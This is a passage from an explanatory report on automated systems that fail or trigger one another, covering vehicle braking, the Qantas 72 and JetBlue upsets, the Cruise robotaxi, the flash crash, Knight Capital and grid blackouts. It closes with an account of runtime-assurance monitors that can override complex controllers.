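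That 90% measures how common the systems are, not how well they perform. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes what 20 manufacturers promised in a voluntary agreement in 2016. IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, negotiated the agreement with NHTSA. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph and then hits the target therefore passes. Stopping from 80 km/h, as the federal standard requires, means removing about six times as much energy as that slowdown does. IIHS says that many current models do far better than the agreement requires, and that manufacturers improved them after IIHS introduced its own, harder tests.

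NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of 354 million dollars a year. The loss from a two-year delay would be smaller than this estimate implies if manufacturers keep improving their systems to earn good consumer ratings, but larger if they postpone expensive sensors until the law requires them.

### Phantom braking

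Drivers call false activations *phantom braking*. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. The investigation covers about 250,000 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, according to Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane, though the agency reported no crashes at the time. The investigation was still open in late November 2026.

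Eighteen complaints amount to one for every 14,000 trucks, but this is not the rate of false activations, because many drivers never file a complaint and one complaint may cover several incidents. Land Line reports that when the government asked for comments on a separate plan to require automatic braking in heavy trucks, drivers described systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass and for guard rails on a bend. The magazine belongs to an association of truck drivers that is sceptical of the plan. The association's vice-president, Lewie Pugh, argues that results from cars do not apply to trucks, because a tanker full of moving liquid has to stop differently from a trailer loaded with paper towels.

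A better-known NHTSA investigation, into sudden braking in Tesla cars, dealt with cruise control and driver assistance, though it is often cited as evidence about emergency braking. The agency opened it in February 2022 after 354 complaints and closed it in July 2026. Drivers switch on cruise control and driver assistance themselves, and these systems constantly adjust the car's speed, whereas emergency braking runs in the background and acts only when a crash seems imminent. The complaints show that drivers find unexpected braking alarming, but they should not be included in counts of false emergency braking.

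The danger of a false activation depends on how hard and how long the car brakes, and on who is behind it. Suppose a driver is following one second behind at 80 km/h and needs 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars can brake at 9 m/s². If the car ahead brakes fully for one second, then releases the brakes, the gap shrinks from 22 metres to about 9. If it keeps braking fully, the second car hits it with a speed difference of about 49 km/h. If it braked at 0.25 g, the second driver would have plenty of time, even if the first car came to a stop. The false activations that stopped trucks in their lane are therefore the worrying ones.

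Braking for no reason could injure many people across a whole country even if each event rarely caused harm. If each of the roughly 280 million vehicles in the United States did this once a year, and one in 10,000 of these events injured someone, there would be 28,000 injuries a year, more than the 24,000 that NHTSA expects the standard to prevent. If each vehicle did it once every ten years instead, there would be 2,800 injuries a year, and the standard would be clearly worthwhile. Nobody has published reliable figures for how often false activations happen or what share of them cause injuries, so the data NHTSA is now requesting matter more than the number of complaints.

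## What happens when the automatic response is itself the danger?

Phantom braking is usually easy to undo, but many other automatic responses are not, so engineers prefer to give a system a safe state it can enter when its data are doubtful. A press, for example, can stop even if its controls aren't sure a hand is in the way. An aircraft's flight-control computers have no such safe state and must keep moving the control surfaces, even on doubtful data.

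How safe it is for a car to stop depends on where it stops. A driver travelling at 120 km/h who takes 2.5 seconds to react, the time US road designers allow, needs 145 metres to stop behind a stationary car. If that car is past a bend, the driver may not see it from that far away. A self-driving car may therefore pull over after a fault or a crash. This takes it out of the traffic, but pulling over is safe only if the software has correctly judged what is beside, in front of and underneath the car.

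### The filter on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computers twice pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The computers were following fixed rules, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes in detail.

The rules concerned the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers lower the nose when the angle passes a limit. Three separate units supplied the measurement. On this flight, unit 1 began to mix short false values, or spikes, with correct ones, and marked the spikes as valid. Its processor had probably put the label of one measurement on the value of another.

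The computers compared the three units' values 25 times a second. If one unit's value differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers stopped using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

For most measurements, the computers then used the middle value, which one faulty unit cannot shift far. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2 instead, because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle value wrong even if the sensor on the left is correct.

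A single false value can shift an average a long way, so the designers added two protections. A limiter kept the average from changing quickly. And if unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored both and kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the current average once, without applying the limiter or comparing the units. The table shows how two spikes could pass, based on an Airbus simulation that matched the recorded movement of the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose.

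| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Flight-control computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First spike begins | Starts the hold and keeps using 2.3°, the last good value |
| Under 1 s | First spike ends | Keeps unit 1 in use, because the error was too short |
| Before 1.2 s | Second spike begins, at 50.6° | Ignores it, because the hold is still running |
| 1.2 s | Second spike continues | Ends the hold and averages 50.6° and 2.3°, which gives about 26° |
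| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Lowers its value only gradually, because of the limiter |
| About 3 s | Correct values | Ends the nose-down command as the value falls below the limit |

The limiter was meant to keep out false values, but it prolonged this one. The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the hold, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch.

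The aircraft lost 690 feet, and the sudden movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Among those whose position investigators could establish, 31% of people wearing seat belts were hurt, compared with 93% of those sitting without one.

The two time limits worked well separately. The computers would have rejected unit 1 if the first spike had lasted longer, and a second spike at almost any other moment would have had no effect. In 2006 the same unit had sent spikes for half an hour without disturbing the flight. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

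### A repair that created the fault

The hold was added as a safety improvement. The original rules came from the smaller A320 and did not include one. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the rules to prevent this. It set the hold at 1.2 seconds, after which the computers had to take a fresh value, because it considered that the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value during a sharp manoeuvre.

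The safety assessment covered a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but it listed only one way for false data to cause it. Two units would have to fail at once, with an estimated chance below one in a billion per flight hour. The supplier's analysis of how its unit might fail did not include repeated spikes, so Airbus had no particular reason to test for them. The ATSB concludes that systematically checking the rules with all kinds of input, especially where they switched from one mode to another, would probably have revealed the flaw.

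Backup computers did not help either. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and separate teams had written their software, but from the same specification. After the first pitch-down, a slight difference in timing between the channels made the system transfer control of the elevators to another computer. That computer applied the same rules to the same false data, and the second pitch-down came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first.

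Airbus later removed the hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose values keep jumping.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the taxi, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent's review did not cover safety engineering, but Koopman (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, used its report and a parallel one by a law firm to reconstruct the events and draw safety lessons.

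Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi had at first correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. Then she dropped out of view of the taxi's laser scanner, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led to what the taxi did next. The software had lost track of where the woman was, mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, and did not recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. So instead of staying where it was, the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

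Pulling over would be reasonable after a real side collision, such as a scrape from a passing car, because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash. The rule was wrong here because the car applied it to a different kind of accident.

The car also had evidence against its classification. Electrek (2024) reports that Exponent found that a left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. A person who disappears from view just in front of the bumper at the moment of impact is most likely under the car, but the software, as in Tempe, failed to carry over information from a moment earlier.

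Time pressure explains less here than on the Qantas flight. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi stopped before starting the second manoeuvre. It had to brake within a fraction of a second, but once it had stopped, it had no comparable deadline for moving again.

### Corrupted data in an Airbus A320

A more recent case is less clear. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a blog's copy of the NTSB's preliminary report, gives the loss of height as only about 100 feet. Even so, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

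Attention soon turned to the elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which help control pitch and roll. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that "a significant number" of A320-family aircraft might be affected. It told airlines to act at once, and European and US regulators made the measures mandatory the same day. In the worst case, according to Airbus's description quoted by AirInsight, the elevator could move strongly enough to exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear.

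Radiation can flip a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, when a fast particle strikes a chip. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains the usual protections. Several channels can do the same calculation and outvote one that has gone wrong. Software can also keep three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, to detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. Daniels, who worked on such software for the A380's landing gear, suspects that the latest ELAC software had a new function without enough of this protection. He calls this a guess, since Airbus had published no details.

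The remedy was to return to the previous software version, which was possible within a month of the incident because airlines had already flown with it. The A330 needed new rules, and Qantas did not finish installing the first revision until November 2009, 13 months after the accident. Until then, its pilots had a procedure for switching off a faulty unit by hand.

The cause is still in dispute. The French notice does not mention radiation and says the pitch-down probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that the plaintiffs rely on this account and allege that the airline knew of a recurring fault during such switches. Both explanations could be true, because corrupted data might have triggered the switch. The NTSB's preliminary report lists the software design only as a possible contributing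 factor. Without knowing which data went wrong, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the computer responded correctly to a false value or produced a false command.

### Right response, wrong situation

The Qantas and Cruise systems failed in much the same way. Each misidentified its situation and gave a response that would have suited the situation it had identified. Lowering the nose, as the Qantas system did, is how an aircraft escapes a stall. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also followed its rules using false sensor data. Testing the response alone would not reveal such a fault, because the response is right when the input is correct.

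In both cases, contradictory information was already on board. Two healthy units on the Qantas aircraft showed a normal angle of attack, and the taxi's camera showed the woman's legs. Neither design compared the available information just before the harmful action, so more sensors might not have helped.

On the Qantas aircraft, comparing the three units once more at the end of the hold would have taken at most one 40-millisecond cycle. But the comparison would have shown only that unit 1 disagreed with the other two, which was also true on the 1991 test flight, when unit 1 was right. Distinguishing the two situations required a different kind of evidence.

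The ATSB mentions one possible check, comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose above the horizon. In level flight, the two are roughly equal. An aircraft with its nose 2 or 3 degrees up can have an angle of attack of 26 degrees only if it is falling steeply, and this one was holding its height. The ATSB adds that such checks look obvious only in hindsight, and that each one makes the system more complex and may introduce faults of its own.

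### What a second look costs

A system can check its first judgement in several ways, and the drawback of each depends mainly on what the machine does during the check. The table shows how much each method adds to the stopping distance if the danger is real, for a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 9 m/s².

| Method | Time taken | Added stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, without braking | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |
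| Brake at half strength while checking | 0.3 s | 2.0 m |
| Wait for a second sensor that delivers ten readings a second | Up to 0.1 s | Up to 1.4 m |
| Pause for one second before braking | 1 s | 13.9 m |
| Pause for one second after stopping, before moving again | 1 s | None |

Partial braking during the check adds little stopping distance because the car is already losing speed. Braking at a fraction k of full strength for a time t adds about as much distance as waiting (1 − k)·t without braking. For example, braking at half strength for 0.3 seconds adds about as much distance as waiting 0.15 seconds. If the hazard turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only 5 km/h and can speed up again.

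The method works only if a weaker version of the action does less harm and the harm can be undone. The Qantas pilots could bring their aircraft back to 37,000 feet, but they could not undo the injuries of the people who had hit the ceiling. On the JetBlue flight, a loss of about 100 feet was enough to injure 22 people. Pulling over with a person under the car is dangerous however slowly the car moves.

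The A330's main stall protection did vary its response with the danger of being wrong. At higher altitudes, it acted at once. Below 500 feet, where an unnecessary dive would be most dangerous, it acted only after the angle of attack had stayed above the limit for two seconds. The false value on the Qantas flight exceeded the limit for about 1.8 seconds, so the delay, had it applied at that altitude, would just have blocked this protection's part of the first pitch-down. It would not have blocked the larger part, which came from a second function without such a delay. The delay also makes stall protection act two seconds late when the danger is real.

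Checking a second sensor usually takes less time than pausing, but the second sensor has to fail for different reasons from the first, unlike sensors 2 and 3 on the A330. Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the system miss more dangers. If two independent sensors each catch 99% of dangers and the system acts only when both do, it misses about 2% instead of 1%. That may be acceptable for a follow-up manoeuvre, which the system can usually postpone, but it is harder to accept for the first emergency response.

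Of these methods, pausing before a follow-up manoeuvre has the smallest drawback for a car that has already stopped. Uber's car in Tempe paused for a second while travelling at 70 km/h, and covered about 19 metres in that time. The Cruise taxi could have paused for a second without moving. The pause would have blocked the lane for a little longer, which matters on a motorway or a railway crossing but hardly on a city street where a car has just hit someone.

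The system has to get new information during the pause, however. More than two and a half minutes passed between the Qantas pitch-downs, but unit 1 was still connected and the second one still happened. A taxi that waited ten seconds and then used the same classification would still have pulled over. Its software would have needed a stricter rule that kept the car in place after a collision until there was positive evidence that nobody was underneath. A person could provide that evidence by looking at the camera images, and there is enough time to ask one when the car is stopped.

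## What happens when many fast systems react to one another?

The Qantas computers and the Cruise taxi each misinterpreted a situation, but a group of machines can cause a disaster even when each one reads its sensors correctly and responds as designed. This can happen when they all monitor the same signal, such as a price or a voltage, and each response pushes the signal towards the level that triggers the next machine. The best-documented cases come from financial markets and power grids, and mostly involved fixed rules rather than learned models.

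### Ten power plants with staggered limits

Suppose ten power plants feed the same part of a grid, and each disconnects itself when the voltage gets too high for its equipment. The first disconnects at 431 kV (431,000 volts), the next at 432, and so on up to 440. While connected, each plant helps hold the voltage down, so every disconnection raises it for the plants still connected.

| Voltage after a disturbance | Rise per disconnection | Plants that disconnect | Final voltage |
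|---|---|---|---|
| 431.0 kV | 0.8 kV | 1 | 431.8 kV |
| 431.5 kV | 0.8 kV | 3 | 433.9 kV |
| 431.0 kV | 1.1 kV | 10 | 442.0 kV |

The outcome depends mainly on whether each disconnection raises the voltage by more than the 1 kV between one plant's limit and the next. If the rise is smaller, the chain stops after a few plants. If it is larger, a disturbance just large enough to disconnect the first plant disconnects all ten. Testing one plant alone would not reveal the difference, because its limit is the same in every row.

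Giving all the plants the same limit doesn't solve the problem. If all ten disconnected at 435 kV, a disturbance that raised the voltage to 434.9 kV would disconnect none of them, but one that raised it to 435 kV would disconnect them all at once. A regulator that lowered the voltage by 0.4 kV after each disconnection would help more. It would cut the net rise in the last row from 1.1 to 0.7 kV and stop the chain after one plant, provided it acted before the next plant disconnected.

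### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traces the crash to a large sale of E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price.

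At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon began selling, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster, as The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains.

According to the joint report, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone would have allowed the program to sell another 2,400 contracts. Because the volume came largely from machines passing the same contracts back and forth, it was a poor sign of how much the market could absorb, although volume is often a reasonable one.

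By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to an extract from the report in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010). Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

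Individual shares kept falling. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes many firms withdrawing from the market when they hit their safety thresholds. Each withdrawal was a sensible precaution, since the firm's data might have been wrong, but together they removed the buyers that everyone else was relying on. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

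Some critics dispute the report's account. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, less than half of the total sold by all long-term sellers. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large deceptive orders in the same market that day. He later pleaded guilty, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

High-frequency traders also seem to have been less of a cause than their reputation suggests. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before it. The relationship between these traders' positions and prices did not change when prices fell, but their ordinary behaviour was enough to speed up the fund's program. They and the other short-term traders together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed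 a sale of 75,000.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its program did not register that its own trades had already filled customers' orders. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's servers, and nobody checked. The old software on that server split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A function had once stopped the program when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved that function years earlier and never retested the program.

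The server therefore kept sending orders. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a copy of the regulator's announcement, reports that Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill just 212. Other firms' programs could not detect that the orders were a mistake and traded with Knight as usual.

The SEC's enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes 97 automatic emails that reported an error to Knight's staff before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers fail in the same way.

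The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought shares worth about $3.5 billion and owed other shares worth about $3.15 billion. At that average pace, the trades would have triggered an automatic control within a second. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

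### Price swings too fast for people

Smaller swings happen far more often. *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to early 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. The pattern of these events changed at durations below roughly a second, which the researchers interpreted as a shift to a market where machines react only to other machines.

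The count shows that people could not have intervened, but not that machines were triggering one another's trades, because the price data do not identify who traded. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute most such events to a type of order that takes all the shares on offer at one exchange, regardless of better prices elsewhere. A single large order of this kind can move a price ten steps in a few milliseconds without any chain reaction.

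### Do trading halts calm a market?

Unlike an aircraft, a market can stop for five minutes with little harm to most people, so exchanges have several ways to block or stop trading. A *price band* blocks trades outside a set range, a *trading halt* temporarily stops everyone from trading, and a *kill switch* stops a single firm's orders. The law firm WilmerHale's summary of the lessons, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, includes controls that stop a system when it behaves abnormally. A person pressing a button would have been too slow to keep Knight within its $2 million limit.

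The flash crash did not trigger the market-wide halts in force in 2010 because the index did not fall far enough. Soon afterwards, according to testimony from the SEC, the exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10% in five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

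The five-second pause in the E-mini is the best-known evidence that halts work. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. Buyers could therefore gather before trading restarted with an auction. But this is one case, and the price might have recovered without the pause.

Halts can also hasten selling, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. This pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index had moved 5%, and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. On the fourth trading day, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about a minute, and the authorities abandoned the rule that evening. The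 two limits were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately.

The US had a better experience with trading halts in March 2020. Trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days after the market fell 7%, and the next limit was at 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found that the halts had worked as intended and saw no significant magnet effect, although these organisations were partly judging their own rules. The halts also happened during a pandemic, and nobody can say how prices would have moved without them.

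Halting only part of a market can cause new problems. On 24 August 2015, US price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Programs normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds, but they could not do so reliably while the fund or some of those shares had stopped trading.

### How a grid relay decides

A power grid cannot pause, because generation must match demand continuously and a short circuit can destroy equipment within seconds. Each line therefore has *protection relays*, devices that trigger a circuit breaker to open based on the voltage and current they measure.

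A common type of relay divides the voltage by the current. On a healthy 230 kV line, each wire might be at 133,000 volts relative to the ground and carry 1,000 amperes, a ratio of 133 ohms. In a short circuit, the voltage at the relay might drop to 40,000 volts and the current jump to 20,000 amperes, giving 2 ohms. If the whole line has 5 ohms, the fault is about 40% of the way along it. The relay trips at once if the fault is within roughly the first 80% of its line. For a more distant fault, it usually waits a few tenths of a second so that a closer relay can act first, unless the relay at the other end signals that the fault is on their shared line.

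The measurement takes about one *cycle*, a full swing of the alternating current, which lasts 16.7 milliseconds in North America and 20 in Europe. The breaker then takes another cycle or two to interrupt the current. Many faults, such as those from lightning, disappear once the current stops, so the equipment then switches the line back on to test whether the fault is gone.

One company normally coordinates all the relays in an area so that a fault disconnects only the damaged line. Equipment owned by power plants and customers has its own protection, and the next two cases began there.

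### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power within half a minute of the first large disconnection. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by too much voltage.

Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it, as lightly loaded lines do, raises the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

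Earlier that day, operators had reduced the load on some lines to calm oscillations in the grid. This worked, but it also raised the voltage. POWER Magazine reports that large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW in the minute before the first disconnection. As a result, the plants absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
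| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three groups of disconnections add up to about 2,000 MW, or 8% of Spain's demand at the time (25,638 MW, according to Digital Substation). Losing that generation was serious in itself, but each plant also stopped absorbing reactive power when it disconnected. This raised the voltage, which then affected the next plants, as in the example with ten plants.

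Spain's operating limits left little room to stop this. The highest normal voltage on its 400 kV grid was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

Some equipment also disconnected earlier than it should have. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings did not follow the requirements or did not suit the grid. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, its 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The protection had responded to the voltage on the other side, where a local network collected power from several plants. The blackout is therefore only partly a case of units that were each safe on their own.

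Spain's *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low, and had no time to switch the disconnected reactors back on.

An automatic defence system acted in time but could not help. It cuts off customers when the frequency falls, so that demand matches generation again. This also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The designers had built the system for a shortage of generation, and it responded correctly to the falling frequency, but the underlying problem was high voltage.

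### Data centres that left the grid together

On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrestor caused a short circuit on a 230 kV line in Virginia, and customers rather than power plants disconnected from the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found in its *Incident Review* that the relays worked correctly. The equipment tested the line several times, and each attempt caused another short circuit. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for between 42 and 66 milliseconds each time.

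Data centres switch to batteries during such a dip, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disappeared then. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, and much of it did not return for hours.

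Both sets of rules make sense separately. Testing a line several times can restore it without sending out a repair crew, and a data centre has reason to disconnect from a supply that fails three times in a minute. Together, the rules turned one broken part into a loss of demand as large as a big power station's output. Voltage and frequency rose modestly, and operators corrected the rise.

A larger event on 22 July 2026 came closer to a chain reaction. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, reports that data centres using 2,970 MW stopped drawing power from the grid after a fault on a 230 kV line. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led other data centres using 1,099 MW to do the same about a minute later. Demand fell by roughly 3,800 MW overall, the largest such loss PJM has experienced.

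This account is preliminary, and high voltage may not fully explain the second wave. The timeline that accompanies Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, shows two more attempts to switch the faulty line back on, 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, and the new voltage dips could have contributed.

Disconnecting from the grid early protects data centres' computers, but other grid users bear the risk. Until now, US reliability standards have not applied to data centres. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to propose binding standards for them by the end of the year. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* quotes NERC's warning that changes in demand within seconds leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

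Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the commission in November. According to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, NERC's draft covers sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. Twenty 49 MW sites with identical protection could still disconnect almost 1,000 MW of load at once.

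Wharton expected NERC's first phase to cover connection requirements and the data planners need to simulate these sites. Rules on how much disturbance a data centre must tolerate before it may disconnect would probably follow in 2027. Only those rules would directly prevent a repeat, although better data would help operators predict one.

### Would learned systems move together?

The fund's selling program, Knight's server, the power plants and the data centres all followed rules written by people. These cases show that fast systems can trigger one another, but they are not evidence about AI. The arithmetic of the ten plants still applies to AI, because a plant's limit has the same effect on the voltage whether an engineer or a neural network sets it.

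Learned systems from different companies may also make the same mistake at the same moment if they were trained on the same data or built on the same supplier's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The models answered written questions with no time pressure, so the result doesn't show that fast controllers would fail together.

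Asking for help is a cautious choice for one driverless car, but it can overload the staff who answer when many identical cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the street. The company explained that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. Hundreds of cars asked at once, so the staff fell behind and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

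Financial authorities worry about a similar effect in trading. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the largest economies, also listed similar behaviour in markets among the risks it wanted members to monitor. Neither body identified a crash that learned models had caused.

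However, language models may copy others less than human traders do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had designed to study herding in people. The models relied more on their own information than human traders did. But they could be made to follow the herd when instructed to maximise profit, which is what a trading firm would want. The game was also much slower and simpler than a real market.

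The claim that similar learned models would make crashes more frequent or more severe therefore remains conjecture. Such models would certainly make the risk harder to calculate in advance. An engineer can list the voltages at which ten plants disconnect and set them further apart. A learned system often has no such list, so engineers would have to run many copies together in a simulation and look for the disturbance that triggers them. The simulation is useful only if the other participants react too, because replaying recorded prices or voltages leaves out the changes that the systems cause.

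## How can a fast decision be kept within safe bounds?

Engineers often cannot list everything a learned system might do, but they can limit which of its commands reach equipment such as brakes. A design called *runtime assurance* lets a simple, verified monitor override a complex controller during operation. It works whether the controller uses fixed rules or a neural network, because the monitor checks what a command would do, regardless of how the controller chose it.

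### A simple backup for a complex controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A backup controller can do much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A monitor selects which controller to use. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the combination as having the backup's safety and the complex controller's features.

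Sha illustrated this with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, a slow but proven program sorts the list again. The final list is correct no matter how bad the fast program is. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, Foo says Sha argued that reliability depends on having such a simple core, and that merely building a system from diverse components may reduce reliability.

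A moving machine cannot redo a bad movement, so the monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if a backup that takes over in that state keeps the machine safe from then on. A car 10 metres from a wall is in a recoverable state at walking pace, but not at 60 km/h.

### When the monitor must take over

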